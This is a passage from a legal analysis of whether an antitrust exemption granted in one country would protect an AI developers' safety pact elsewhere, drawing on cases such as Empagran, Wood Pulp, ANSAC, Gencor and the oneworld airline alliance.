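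In *Hartford Fire*, comity was a possible reason for a court to decline a case that Congress had given it. The vitamin companies in *Empagran* had no true conflict to rely on, but they won because Breyer used comity earlier in the analysis, to decide whom the Sherman Act protects. Scalia, who had argued for roughly this role in his *Hartford Fire* dissent, agreed with the result. Comity of this kind helps a company only against customers who suffered their losses abroad, so it would not have helped the London reinsurers and does not help an AI developer against claims by American subscribers.

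Breyer's question about Canada, Britain and Japan is also a little misleading. The legal scholar Ralf Michaels, in a critique discussed on the Transnational Litigation Blog, pointed out that the cartel's members were mostly European, while the buyers before the Court came from countries such as Ukraine, Ecuador and Panama. Ecuador had no general competition law until 2011, so Empagran, an Ecuadorian company, had almost no alternative to American law. The deference to foreign governments mainly benefited the companies that had overcharged Empagran.

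### Why an indirect link is not enough

The Supreme Court had only assumed that the foreign overcharges were independent of the American ones, and it sent the case back so that the buyers could argue otherwise. They argued, with sound economic reasoning, that the cartel could overcharge customers in Ecuador only because it was also overcharging customers in America. Batches of the same vitamin are largely interchangeable and easy to ship. If American prices had stayed low, foreign buyers would have ordered from the United States, or traders would have shipped American vitamins to them, and the cartel's foreign prices would have collapsed.

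Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Empagran SA, et al v. F Hoffman-Laroche, et al*, Judge Karen Henderson (2005) accepted that the buyers' theory was plausible but ruled against them. They had shown *but-for causation*, meaning that they would not have suffered without the high American prices. But the Act requires *proximate causation*, a direct link between the American effect and the plaintiff's loss. The buyers' losses came directly from the prices they paid abroad, which the American prices had at most helped to keep up. Henderson relied partly on the words "gives rise to" and partly on comity, because a looser test would have brought back the interference the Supreme Court had just rejected. The Justice Department and the FTC had asked for this outcome in a joint brief that warned against turning American courts into "world courts".

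A foreign plaintiff can sometimes meet the test by showing that harm in America directly caused its own harm abroad. Henderson's example was a radio station in the British Virgin Islands whose rival had allegedly exaggerated its own reach to advertisers. American businesses overpaid the rival for advertising, and the station lost them as customers.

The decision on remand probably matters more in practice than the Supreme Court's. A worldwide cartel usually has to keep prices high everywhere, or traders will undercut it, so the American and foreign overcharges are rarely independent. If but-for causation had been enough, plaintiffs could have revived most of the excluded claims by submitting an economist's report on that link.

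### Components and app stores

The causal link is harder to judge when a product enters the United States as part of another product. Motorola and its foreign subsidiaries bought display panels for mobile phones from Asian manufacturers that had fixed the price. Posner (2014), in *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation*, divided the panels into three groups:

- About 1% went straight to Motorola in the United States, which could sue over them.
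- Another 42% went to the subsidiaries, which built them into phones and shipped the phones to Motorola for sale to Americans.
- The remaining 57% ended up in phones sold abroad, which could not support an American claim at all.

The appeal was mostly about the 42%. Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, was willing to assume a direct effect on American trade. But the subsidiaries were the immediate victims, and they had to sue under foreign law. Motorola had chosen to set up foreign companies, with whatever tax and legal advantages they brought, and could not disregard their separate status when it wanted triple damages. Motorola was also not the first buyer, and under *Illinois Brick* (1977) generally only the first buyer from a cartel can claim federal damages, because courts find it too hard to trace how much of an overcharge each buyer passes on.

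The ruling can leave a cartel's American victims with no federal claim for damages. *Extraterritoriality and Input Cartels* (2014) criticised an earlier, since-withdrawn version and compared price-fixing on parts made for a particular phone to "a bullet straight through to the phone buyer's purse". The final opinion answers some of this criticism by accepting that the effect on Americans may be direct. It limits private lawsuits but not prosecutions, as Orrick's *The World in U.S. Courts Special Edition* (2014) emphasised. A jury had already convicted AU Optronics over the same cartel.

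In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit was more generous to foreign buyers. NHK Spring, a Japanese company, had pleaded guilty to fixing the price of suspension assemblies, the parts that hold a hard drive's recording head above the disk. The disk-drive maker Seagate bought nearly all of its assemblies through subsidiaries in Thailand and Singapore. According to Seagate, those subsidiaries had no say over price, quantity or timing; a team in Minnesota negotiated with suppliers every quarter and told the subsidiaries what to order. The Ninth Circuit held that the parts were not imports, even though about a third of them later reached the United States inside finished drives. But it thought Seagate might still satisfy the Act, because a binding contract had applied the inflated American price to purchases abroad, whereas the vitamin buyers had relied on a long chain of market reactions to connect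 American prices to foreign ones. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to check how tightly the American prices bound the subsidiaries.

NHK Spring's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to reverse the Ninth Circuit, and it identifies a weak point in the ruling. The Ninth Circuit identified the American effect as the overcharge that other companies paid on assemblies sold in the United States. But the price negotiated for Seagate is what hurt its Thai subsidiary, and a sale from one foreign company to another does not obviously become American commerce because its price was negotiated in Minnesota. Seagate replied that the ruling rests on a "unique record" and will not bring a flood of lawsuits, according to MLex's *Seagate opposes US high court review of antitrust case against NHK* (2026). On 5 October 2026 the justices invited the Solicitor General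 to give the government's views, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *NHK Spring v. Seagate Technology* (2026).

A Canadian's lawsuit against Google is closer to a case about AI subscriptions. Connor Hurley bought apps in Canada through Google's store and argued that the commissions Google charged developers in the United States had raised the prices he paid. Judge James Donato dismissed the case in March 2026 because it "concerns Canadian consumers purchasing products in Canada", according to MLex's *'Thematic copycat' of Epic Games antitrust suit dismissed by US judge* (2026). Hurley appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Google, argues that independent app developers set the prices and so broke the causal link. AI companies could not use that argument against their own subscribers, because they set the subscription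 price.

### An example with American and European subscribers

Suppose a worldwide pact among American developers leaves subscribers with worse models than competition would have produced. The loss is $100 million for subscribers in the United States and $150 million for those in Europe, and the pact is illegal in both places.

| Subscribers | Loss | Where they sue | Maximum damages |
|---|---|---|---|
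| American | $100 million | US federal court | $300 million |
| European | $150 million | National courts in Europe | $150 million, plus interest |
| Total | $250 million | | $450 million, plus interest |

The Americans bought at home from American companies, so the 1982 Act does not bar their claims. The *Buist* plaintiffs are in this position. The Europeans' subscriptions are foreign trade, so the general exclusion applies. The Europeans can show that the pact had a direct effect in the United States, because Americans lost $100 million, but that loss did not cause their own. If they could sue in America, they would be entitled to $450 million, and the developers' total exposure would be $750 million. They could not avoid the Act's limits by suing under California's antitrust statute, because federal judges there have applied the same limits to state claims.

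The Europeans have a better argument than the vitamin buyers had. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a delay in California is automatically a delay in Paris, with no traders or shipping costs in between. The Europeans could compare the single model to Seagate's single price. The likely answer is that the pact harmed both groups at the same time, and that the Americans' harm did not cause the Europeans' harm. The vitamin buyers lost even though they also alleged a single worldwide price.

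Some corporate customers might recover more. Suppose $20 million of the European loss fell on subsidiaries whose American parent had negotiated one binding price for the whole group, and the pact had inflated that price. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, they might recover $60 million in California, leaving $130 million to claim in Europe and bringing the total to $490 million. In Chicago they would probably get nothing. If an American bought an accounting program built on one of the models, *Illinois Brick* would bar a claim for federal damages because the accounting company was the direct customer, though many states allow such claims under their own law.

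European subscribers probably would not collect the full $150 million, because they would have to claim it country by country. In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice let Dutch courts hear a damages claim on behalf of Dutch users of Apple's App Store, partly because Apple had designed that store for the Dutch market (MacRumors, 2025). The claim uses a Dutch collective-action procedure (Elkerbout and Wolters). In countries without an effective procedure of this kind, hardly anyone would sue over the $20 or $30 each subscriber might have lost.

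An exemption under US or EU law removes only the claims brought under that law. If Congress had granted the pact antitrust immunity before it began, the Americans would lose their $300 million claim, but the Europeans could still claim their $150 million. If the pact instead met the four conditions of Article 101, claims under EU law would fail, but the developers would still owe American subscribers up to $300 million.

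Courts cannot easily divide a limit on training by country, the way they can divide damages. If an American judge protected American subscribers by ordering the developers to abandon the pact, it would end for Europeans too, even if European authorities had approved the slower pace. *Empagran* would not prevent the order, because the plaintiffs would be Americans complaining of harm at home.

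## Wood Pulp and soda ash: US-exempted export associations condemned in Europe

Since 1918, American exporters have been allowed to fix their foreign prices together if they register an association and do not interfere with the American market. The European Commission has acted against two of these associations, one that set prices for wood pulp and one that wanted to sell soda ash, a raw material for glass, in Europe. These cases are the closest precedents for a safety agreement that the US exempts from antitrust law but the Commission punishes.

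### What the Webb-Pomerene Act exempts

The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Promotion of Export Trade*, takes export associations outside the Sherman Act on several conditions:

- The association must exist only for export trade and do nothing else.
- It must not restrain trade within the United States.
- It must not restrain the exports of American competitors who stay outside it.
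- It must not artificially move American prices for the kind of goods it exports, or substantially lessen competition at home.

An association must file its membership and rules with the FTC within 30 days of its creation and update them every January, but it does not need approval. If the FTC later finds a violation, it recommends changes and refers any association that ignores them to the Attorney General.

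Few exporters use the Webb-Pomerene Act, probably in part because the 1982 Act at issue in *Empagran* already lets American companies make arrangements that harm only foreigners. The FTC's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* listed seven registered associations in May 2005.

AI developers could not use the Act for the test agreement, because it covers only "goods, wares, or merchandise" and access to a model over the internet is probably a service. *Jurisdiction over Export Conduct*, a casebook chapter, explains that a second statute, the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, does cover services. But it too protects only conduct that leaves competition in the United States largely intact, and a pause in training would delay the models that Americans buy. Developers would need a new exemption from Congress, and the export associations' experience suggests how European authorities would treat it.

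### How the pulp exporters set prices

European paper mills bought about 6.1 million tonnes of bleached sulphate pulp in 1981, mostly from North America and the Nordic countries. Several of the American producers belonged to the Kraft Export Association (KEA), which had registered under the Webb-Pomerene Act in 1952. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 1984* (1985) describes how the association worked. Members met from time to time to agree on minimum prices for most export markets, and a unanimous vote of those present also bound absent members. A member could later charge less but had to tell the association's manager before quoting the lower price. The manager could call a meeting if the discount threatened the agreed prices. Members also agreed not to describe the prices to customers as KEA's.

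Other producers watched KEA's price list. The Norwegian company Borregaard wrote to its London subsidiary in January 1976, "Officially we keep the KEA price," and then explained that it sometimes charged less.

The Commission found that 40 producers from several countries and three trade associations had broken what is now Article 101. It fined 36 of the 43 between 50,000 and 500,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor) each. It fined KEA 50,000 ECU. The Commission accepted that Webb-Pomerene associations were "not as such unlawful" in Europe, but said they had to obey Article 101 if they restricted competition there.

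Because the Commission had never acted against such an association before, it took into account the members' plea that they had not known their dealings inside KEA were illegal in Europe. It made no allowance for their dealings with producers outside KEA. A developer with an American exemption could hardly claim not to know this today.

### "Merely exempts"

The producers challenged the decision in the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled on their objections to the Commission's authority in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*. The court held that EU competition law covers foreign companies that carry out an agreement in the EU, for example by selling there at the agreed price. Later rulings extended the law to conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

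KEA's members also argued that international law obliges two states to use their powers with moderation if their rules put a company under contradictory orders. They said the Commission was interfering in American policy by fining them, because Congress had decided to promote exports through associations like theirs.

The Court did not decide whether international law contains such a rule. It held that the members could not rely on it anyway, because the Webb-Pomerene Act "merely exempts" export cartels and does not require anyone to form one. The members could have obeyed both laws by setting their European prices separately.

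Some Canadian producers explicitly invoked comity. They argued that the Commission had infringed Canada's sovereignty by offering lower fines to producers who made promises about their future conduct. The Court answered in one sentence, treating the argument as another challenge to the Commission's jurisdiction, which it had already upheld.

The Court also noted that the Commission had consulted the American authorities under a 1979 OECD recommendation, and that they had raised no objection about a conflict of jurisdiction. It is unclear how much this mattered. On the Court's main reasoning, an objection would not have created a conflict, because US law would still have only permitted the conduct, not required it. But the judges did mention the lack of objection, so a government that wants the EU to respect its exemption should at least object when consulted. Britain, which had recently fought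 the reach of American antitrust law in the Laker affair, intervened on the Commission's side.

The Court annulled the decision against KEA itself because it found that the association's price recommendations were indistinguishable from its members' own agreements and that it had played no separate part in carrying them out. The annulment did not protect the members. Nor would developers be protected by setting up a body to hold their agreement if the companies still made the decisions.

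### What survived in 1993

Five years later, in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the European Court of Justice examined the evidence and annulled most of the Commission's findings. The Commission had inferred a wide conspiracy largely from producers announcing the same prices at about the same time. The Court held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the one plausible explanation, because companies may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. The Commission had also relied on documents that the producers had no chance to answer.

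These failures of proof and procedure left the 1988 ruling on American permission intact. The finding that KEA's members had agreed prices among themselves also seems to have survived. It was based on the association's rules, which provided for the agreements, rather than on inference.

The 1993 judgment could also help AI developers because the Court held that the quarterly price announcements did not by themselves break Article 101. A producer who announced a price could not be sure what the others would do. By the same reasoning, a developer that publicly announces its own slowdown and waits to see whether anyone follows has probably not made an agreement in Europe. The *Buist* plaintiffs build their American case on announcements of roughly this kind. The Commission can still act over public announcements, as it did in 2016 when it obtained commitments from 14 container shipping lines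 about how they announced price increases. Developers who had privately settled the terms before announcing them would not be protected.

### The soda ash exporters ask first

KEA never told the Commission about its price agreements. The American Natural Soda Ash Corporation (ANSAC), whose members were the six American producers of natural soda ash, did notify the Commission of its plan to sell in Europe through a single organisation. In December 1988 it asked the Commission to clear or exempt the plan, and it kept Europe out of the arrangement while it waited for a decision.

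The European soda ash market needed a new competitor. Solvay, a Belgian company, had almost 60% of sales in the Community, and ICI had more than 90% in Britain and Ireland. Both made synthetic soda ash, which cost more to produce than natural soda ash and contained more chloride. Glassmakers had to pay to remove the chloride or release it as pollution.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 1990* (1991) refused the exemption after two years. ANSAC had argued its case under the same four conditions that a safety agreement would have to meet today:

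| ANSAC's argument | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Natural soda ash is better for the environment | That is a reason to use it, but not a reason to sell it jointly |
| Only the whole American industry together could break into the market | One member already sold in Britain, and one or two could supply the 200,000 tonnes that ANSAC planned |
| Sharing ships and warehouses would save money | ANSAC expected to charge slightly more than its members would have charged separately |
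| Glassmakers wanted a reliable second supplier | They had no particular preference for ANSAC over its individual members |

The Commission thought anti-dumping duties and the rebates Solvay and ICI gave their customers had done more to keep American producers out. The duties had lapsed, and the Commission prohibited the rebates on the same day.

The Commission had told ANSAC repeatedly that it would look favourably on joint storage and transport, but ANSAC would not limit itself to that. American exporters later registered a separate association for Europe. According to its annual report to the FTC, this association handled only transport, storage and similar support for sales that its members made individually. The Commission's refusal therefore seems to have produced a narrower agreement that kept most of the cost savings.

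AI developers should expect similar treatment. The Commission could accept everything they say about the dangers of large training runs and still ask why they need an agreement to address those dangers. The answer is easy for the exchange of findings in the test agreement, since one company cannot exchange findings alone. The pause is harder to justify, but the developers would have a better argument than ANSAC had. ANSAC's savings came from shared ships and warehouses, so its members could keep them without joint pricing. The benefit of a pause comes from the restriction itself, and a developer that pauses alone may only give a rival the lead. That argument would help with the third condition, that the restriction is indispensable, but not with the fourth, that the parties do not eliminate competition.

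ANSAC's American exemption played no part in the Commission's assessment under European law. The decision mentions the Webb-Pomerene Act only to explain what ANSAC was. The exemption did protect ANSAC's members in the United States. International Raw Materials, which operated a shipping terminal in Philadelphia, accused them of using the association to hold down the terminal's fees. Judge Louis Pollak ruled for the members in 1991, and an appeals court agreed the next year.

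The Commission's order covered only Europe, so ANSAC could keep selling jointly everywhere else. A training pause cannot be split by country this way.

### ANSAC in South Africa

ANSAC's second defeat was in South Africa. A rival producer in Botswana complained in 1999, and the competition authority accused ANSAC of price-fixing, which South African law prohibits outright. ANSAC said it was a genuine joint venture that benefited customers. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the law covered foreign conduct with any effect in South Africa, whether harmful or beneficial, but that ANSAC could bring evidence that its arrangement was not really price-fixing.

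ANSAC settled in 2008, nine years into the case. It admitted a breach and agreed to pay a penalty of about 10 million rand, then roughly $1 million. Developers with an American exemption would have to consider every country where they sell, not only the EU and Britain. ANSAC stopped being an association of competitors at the end of 2022, when one of its last two members left and it became a subsidiary of the other, as ANSAC (2023) announced.

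### Gencor: an approval from the country where the mines are

Foreign authorities had little reason to respect the US exemption for either export association, because Congress had allowed the associations' members to overcharge foreigners while forbidding them to overcharge Americans. The merger in *Gencor* seemed to have a stronger claim to deference, since it would have reshaped an industry that mattered greatly to the country that approved it.

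Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one, wanted to combine their platinum mines in South Africa. The South African Competition Board told them in August 1995 that it had no concerns. The Commission prohibited the merger in April 1996 because it would have cut the number of South African suppliers from three to two, and those two would have dominated the world market together. Western Europe bought about a fifth of the world's platinum.

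Gencor argued that the two authorities would be in conflict if a merger lawful in South Africa were unlawful in Brussels. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected this argument in *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), citing *Wood Pulp*. South Africa had not required the companies to merge, so they could satisfy both authorities by staying separate. The court again found it unnecessary to decide whether international law contains a duty of non-interference.

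South Africa's government had written to the Commission five days before the prohibition. It said it did not mean to contest European merger policy, but it preferred to act against collusion when it happened and thought two equally matched mining companies might be better than one dominant one. It asked the Commission to delay the decision until they had talked, but the Commission did not do so.

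The letter's politeness counted against Gencor in court. The judges observed that South Africa had not disputed the Commission's jurisdiction or commented specifically on the merits of this merger, and that neither it nor Gencor had shown how the merger would affect the country's vital economic interests. The judges' reference to vital interests leaves a small opening, because it would have been pointless if such interests could never matter. A government that wanted to protect a safety agreement would need to write earlier and more bluntly, and explain which of its interests were at stake.

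The Commission had its own explanation for South Africa's lack of concern about the merger. South Africans bought little platinum, so a price increase would hurt customers elsewhere, much as an export cartel does. An American exemption for a safety agreement would be different, because American subscribers would bear a large share of any cost. That is a good reason for Brussels to take the exemption more seriously, but neither judgment gives it any legal effect.

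### Does comity bind the Commission?

In *Wood Pulp* the Court of Justice took the position that foreign permission alone does not create a conflict, and the US Supreme Court adopted the same position five years later in *Hartford Fire*. KEA's members and the London reinsurers both lost for this reason, so neither the Americans nor the Europeans can easily complain about the other's approach.

The two systems differ on what happens when a foreign state does require the conduct. American courts can dismiss a case after finding a true conflict, as the Second Circuit did for the Chinese vitamin C exporters. The EU courts have never had to decide what happens when foreign law requires conduct that EU competition law prohibits. They accept that companies are not responsible for conduct that the law of an EU country forces on them, as the Court of Justice explained in a 1997 case about French betting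 on horse races. The same reasoning ought to apply to conduct required by an American order, although this is an inference from the French case.

An order from an EU government might give companies less lasting protection. In 2003, in a case about a cartel of Italian match manufacturers, the Court held that a national competition authority must disregard its own country's legislation if it requires a cartel. Companies can't be penalised for what they did under the legislation before the authority's decision becomes final, but they can be for what they do afterwards. If France ordered developers to agree on a joint pause, they could therefore lose their protection during the pause.

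No EU judgment has annulled a competition decision on grounds of comity, and the Court of Justice has not required the Commission to apply comity when setting fines. In 2006 the Court held that the Commission need not reduce a fine for fixing the price of graphite electrodes to account for penalties that American or Canadian authorities had already imposed on the same worldwide cartel. AI developers could therefore be fined in full on both sides of the Atlantic for the same conduct.

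Comity in the EU therefore depends mostly on the Commission's discretion. The Commission does not have to pursue every complaint, and it could decide that challenging a pause supported by the US government was a poor use of its staff. The companies could not hold it to that decision, and national authorities and courts could still act. An American exemption might be more useful as evidence, though it would add little without findings to support it. If Congress or an agency had investigated and found that a particular danger justified a pause of a particular length, the developers could cite those findings when they tried to prove the four conditions.

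### British courts

British judges have not settled whether a foreign government's permission is a defence to the Chapter I prohibition. They would probably start from *Wood Pulp* and *Gencor*, which were decided when British courts had to follow EU case law, and they would need a reason to depart from those judgments.

British courts use comity mainly to interpret statutes. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, an American engineering company with no presence in Britain, to hand over documents it kept abroad. Judges presume, partly because of comity, that Parliament does not mean to regulate foreigners in their own countries. BMW and Volkswagen then relied on the ruling to resist the CMA, which wanted documents from their German parent companies for a cartel investigation. They won in the Competition Appeal Tribunal in 2023 but lost in the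 Court of Appeal, which thought Parliament must have intended the CMA to be able to investigate foreign companies whose conduct affects British markets.

Parliament has since amended the Chapter I prohibition, leaving judges less to interpret. Since January 2025 it has expressly covered agreements that companies carry out abroad, if those agreements are likely to have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the United Kingdom. For decades Britain had objected when American courts applied a similar test to British companies.

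Even an agreement made under an American order would not fit the exclusions in the Competition Act. The Act exempts agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement, but only if UK law imposes the requirement. Developers under an American order would have to persuade the CMA to hold back or ministers to intervene. Ministers can exclude an agreement for exceptional reasons of public policy or to avoid a conflict with Britain's international obligations. A treaty on the pace of AI development could give them grounds to use the second power.

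## Airline and shipping alliances approved by one authority and restricted by another

AI companies have been asking Congress for the kind of antitrust immunity that airlines can already get. A US aviation statute allows named competitors to set fares and schedules together with full immunity. Like the Webb-Pomerene exemption, that immunity has no force in Europe, and the European Commission and later the CMA each obtained their own terms from the alliance of American Airlines, British Airways and Iberia. The alliance survived because the airlines could comply by changing what they did on only a few routes. In 2014, three container shipping lines abandoned their joint network worldwide after China prohibited it, even though the United States had let it take effect.

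### How the US Transportation Department grants immunity

Many countries bar foreigners from owning their airlines, so carriers from different countries often form joint ventures instead of merging, as Judge Elizabeth Branch (2026) explained in *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation*. In the closest ventures, the partners share revenue regardless of whose aircraft carries the passenger, so they have little reason to compete for the sale. Without antitrust immunity, their agreement on fares would be price-fixing.

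The airlines file their agreement with the Secretary of Transportation, who makes two decisions under the U.S. Code's *Exemption from the antitrust laws*. The first is whether to approve the agreement. The Secretary must approve it if it complies with the aviation statute and is not adverse to the public interest. But if it would substantially reduce competition, the Secretary must reject it unless it meets two conditions:

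- It is necessary to meet a serious transportation need or to achieve important public benefits.
- No reasonably available alternative would do the same with materially less harm to competition.

The public benefits can include "international comity and foreign policy considerations". Comity is usually a reason for an authority to leave foreign conduct alone, but under this statute it can also be a reason for the US government to permit an agreement that harms competition at home.

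The second decision is whether to add immunity. If the agreement does little harm to competition, the Secretary may grant immunity when the public interest requires it. If the agreement does substantial harm and is approved only because of its benefits, the Secretary must grant it. Companies with the more harmful agreement therefore have the stronger claim to immunity, and they also have more to fear from a lawsuit. American and the Australian airline Qantas received approval without immunity in 2011 because they had asked only for approval. They later sought immunity, which the Department tentatively refused in 2016 and granted in 2019.

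Opponents have to prove that an agreement would substantially reduce competition and that a less harmful alternative exists. The airlines have to prove the agreement's benefits. The Attorney General and the Secretary of State may comment but have no veto, so transport officials, not competition officials, make the decision.

Immunity covers only the agreement that the Department has approved, and it usually comes with conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Aviation Antitrust Immunity Cases* lists several kinds:

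- **Excluded routes.** When United and Lufthansa received immunity in 1996, they had to keep competing for tickets sold in the United States to local passengers on non-stop flights from Chicago and Washington to Frankfurt.
- **Slots.** A slot is permission to take off or land at a congested airport at a set time. The Department sometimes makes partners transfer slots to competitors.
- **Time limits.** Delta and the South American airline LATAM received ten years in 2022.
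- **Reporting.** Most partners send the Department a confidential progress report every year, along with detailed data on passengers' journeys.

The Department also normally wants an "open skies" agreement between the governments, which lets airlines fly any route between the two countries as often as they like. In 2002 it approved an alliance between United and the British airline bmi on condition that Britain and the United States reached such an agreement, a condition only the governments could meet. They repeatedly missed deadlines, and the immunity took effect only in March 2008, along with an agreement between the United States and the whole EU.

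The Department can revoke immunity. In 2007 it did so for the International Air Transport Association's fare-setting conferences in major markets. But it has to give good reasons, as a case about Delta and the Mexican airline Aeroméxico showed in August 2026.

The Department had approved their joint venture in 2016 after studying US–Mexico traffic as a whole and then each of its 1,687 pairs of cities. It expected the number of viable competitors to rise in 15 markets and to fall only in small markets with less than 1% of passengers. Its main worry was Mexico City's Benito Juárez airport, where the partners would control almost half the slots. It therefore required the partners to give up 24 pairs of slots there and limited their antitrust immunity to five years.

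While Delta and Aeroméxico's application to renew was pending, the Mexican government cut capacity at the airport, took slots from US airlines and expelled cargo-only carriers. The Department thought the venture was benefiting from these measures, and in September 2025 it ordered an end to the approval and the immunity. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the order. The court found that the Department had examined only one airport, with 21% of US–Mexico flights, and had not explained why it ignored the rest. The Department had also required compliance with open skies for this venture, although it had immunised two ventures with Japanese airlines at a Tokyo airport that the US–Japan agreement partly exempts. All three judges accepted the point about Japan, but one thought the Department could concentrate on a known problem when withdrawing an approval, according to DLA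 Piper's *Eleventh Circuit vacates DOT order terminating the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture's approval* (2026).

This kind of immunity gives much stronger protection than a business review letter, but disputes between governments can still threaten it. Delta and Aeroméxico nearly lost theirs, largely because of Mexican policies they did not control. The Transportation Department may try again to withdraw it, with a fuller analysis.

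### American, British Airways and Iberia in 2010

American Airlines and British Airways first applied for antitrust immunity in January 1997. The U.S. Department of Transportation closed that case in 1999, and the airlines withdrew a second application in 2002, according to the department's *Airline Alliances Operating with Antitrust Immunity* (2017). Britain and the United States still had no open-skies agreement, and competitors could hardly get slots at Heathrow. The 2008 open-skies agreement removed the first obstacle. In August of that year, the two airlines applied again with Iberia, Finnair and Royal Jordanian, their partners in the oneworld alliance.

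The Justice Department opposed the application. It wanted a narrower immunity that excluded several major routes, according to *Approval of oneworld Alliance* (2010) by the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon. The partners would have had to keep competing with each other on those routes. The Transportation Department preferred to let them cooperate everywhere and make it easier for other airlines to compete with them. Its final order of 20 July 2010 required them to transfer four daily pairs of Heathrow slots to competitors for ten years, two for flights to Boston and two for flights to any American city.

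The Commission had opened its own case in April 2009. That September, it told American, British Airways and Iberia that sharing revenue and jointly managing schedules, prices and capacity might break EU antitrust rules (CAPA, *Antitrust*, 2010). The airlines offered commitments on six routes, which the Commission made binding for ten years on 14 July 2010. The airlines had to offer seven daily pairs of slots on four routes from London: three for New York, two for Boston, and one each for Miami and Dallas. A new competitor could choose between Heathrow and Gatwick (CAPA, *British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia commitments to ensure competition*, 2010).

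Slots alone may not be enough for a new competitor, because an airline with one daily flight has trouble attracting business travellers and filling its seats with connecting passengers. Other commitments therefore allowed competitors to sell a return ticket with one leg on an alliance flight, buy seats on the alliance's connecting flights, and let their passengers use the alliance's frequent-flyer schemes, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Atlantic Joint Business Agreement*.

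Only the US authority granted antitrust immunity, although Jones Day's *American Airlines wins antitrust approval for joint venture with British Airways* (2010), a note by American's lawyers, says both authorities did. The Commission closed its investigation in return for the airlines' commitments without deciding whether they had broken Article 101, so national authorities and courts could still examine the alliance. The note's claim that the regulators worked out a harmonised remedy is better supported, since a single trustee, acting for the Commission, also administered the slots that the US order required.

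The two authorities had been studying airline alliances together since March 2008. Their staff jointly interviewed airlines and commissioned an analysis of traffic and fares, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Competition* (2019), a later posting of the announcement. The project compared their rather different methods. The Commission concentrates on pairs of cities, because travellers who need to reach one city can't substitute a flight to another. The Department also considers traffic between whole countries and competition between networks, where an alliance is more likely to show benefits.

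The joint report, published in November 2010, concluded that the authorities could pursue compatible approaches despite important differences in their laws. It appeared four months after the decisions on the oneworld alliance, but the officials had worked together throughout the case. Their cooperation probably helped the airlines more than comity in the legal sense, since neither authority had to defer to the other. Both examined the same market with much the same evidence and chose remedies that the airlines could carry out together.

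### The CMA's investigation from 2018

The commitments the Commission had accepted were due to expire in 2020, and the Commission had no duty to review the alliance again. Five of the six routes began in London, and Britain was about to leave the EU. The CMA therefore opened its own investigation under the Chapter I prohibition on 11 October 2018. The investigation took almost seven years, according to the CMA's *Investigation of the Atlantic Joint Business Agreement*.

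In May 2020 the CMA consulted on new commitments from the airlines, but the pandemic had made the future of transatlantic travel too uncertain for it to accept them. In September it instead issued interim measures that in effect extended the 2010 terms to March 2024. It said that without them an "enforcement gap" would harm competition. In April 2022 it extended the measures by two years. The CMA was able to impose these terms by order even though the airlines had immunity in the US.

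On 21 December 2020, three months after the first British order, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) extended the alliance's immunity to the Irish airline Aer Lingus, which had already signed the agreement but was waiting for the decision before taking part. The two measures did not conflict, because the Department let one more airline coordinate with the others, while the CMA required the group to make room for competitors.

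The CMA consulted again in March 2025. Some respondents, including five airlines, thought the proposed commitments were too weak, and the alliance improved them. On 6 August 2025 the CMA made the improved commitments binding and closed the case without deciding whether the alliance had broken the law. The table compares these commitments with the Commission's terms.

| Route | EU commitments from 2010 | UK commitments from 2025 |
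|---|---|---|
| London–New York | Three daily pairs of slots | None |
| London–Boston | Two daily pairs of slots | One daily pair, and another under certain conditions |
| London–Miami | One daily pair of slots | One daily pair of slots |
| London–Dallas | One daily pair of slots | A minimum number of local passengers each year |
| London–Chicago | No slots, but other help for competitors | One daily pair of slots |
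| Madrid–Miami | No slots, but other help for competitors | None |

The London to Dallas route shows why the remedy had to be tailored to each route. American and British Airways were the only airlines flying it non-stop. Dallas is also American's main hub, which makes the route unattractive to rivals. Delta used the Dallas slots to fly passengers via Atlanta, a poor substitute for a direct flight. In 2025 the CMA stopped trying to find a new competitor and required the alliance to carry a minimum number of passengers whose journeys begin in one city and end in the other. The airlines cannot easily meet that target if they cut flights or raise fares too far.

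Delta won the new Boston slots and Virgin Atlantic the Miami ones, and each should keep its slots until the end of the 2035–36 winter season. In March 2026 the trustee was again inviting applications for Chicago. Alaska Airlines plans to join the alliance and apply for US immunity, according to Comoglio (2026), in *Alaska Airlines to Join Atlantic and Pacific Joint Businesses*.

### P3: two authorities let it through and China refused

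On 18 June 2013, the world's three largest container shipping lines, Maersk of Denmark, MSC of Switzerland and CMA CGM of France, announced the P3 Network, a plan to pool 255 ships on nearly 30 service loops across the Atlantic and Pacific and between Asia and Europe. Skadden's *Navigating Chinese Merger Control* (2014) noted that they called this an "operational, but not commercial" cooperation. The lines would share ships to save fuel and fill larger vessels, but each line would sell its own space and set its own prices.

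In the United States, shipping lines file such agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), a specialist regulator. An agreement takes effect after a waiting period unless the FMC goes to court to stop it, and it is then exempt from antitrust law. The FMC asks whether a loss of competition is likely to unreasonably raise transport costs or unreasonably cut service. It decided by four votes to one that P3 was unlikely to do either, according to Cozen O'Connor's *A New Era For Vessel Sharing Agreements* (2014), and the agreement took effect there on 24 March 2014. The lines had to negotiate separately with ports, tug operators and fuel suppliers. They would also have had to send the FMC special reports, so that it could spot shortages of shipping space early.

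The European Commission told the companies on 3 June that it would not open an investigation and had closed its file. On 17 June, China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited the network. The Ministry had received the filing the previous September and rejected several rounds of proposed remedies, the last of which arrived on 9 June.

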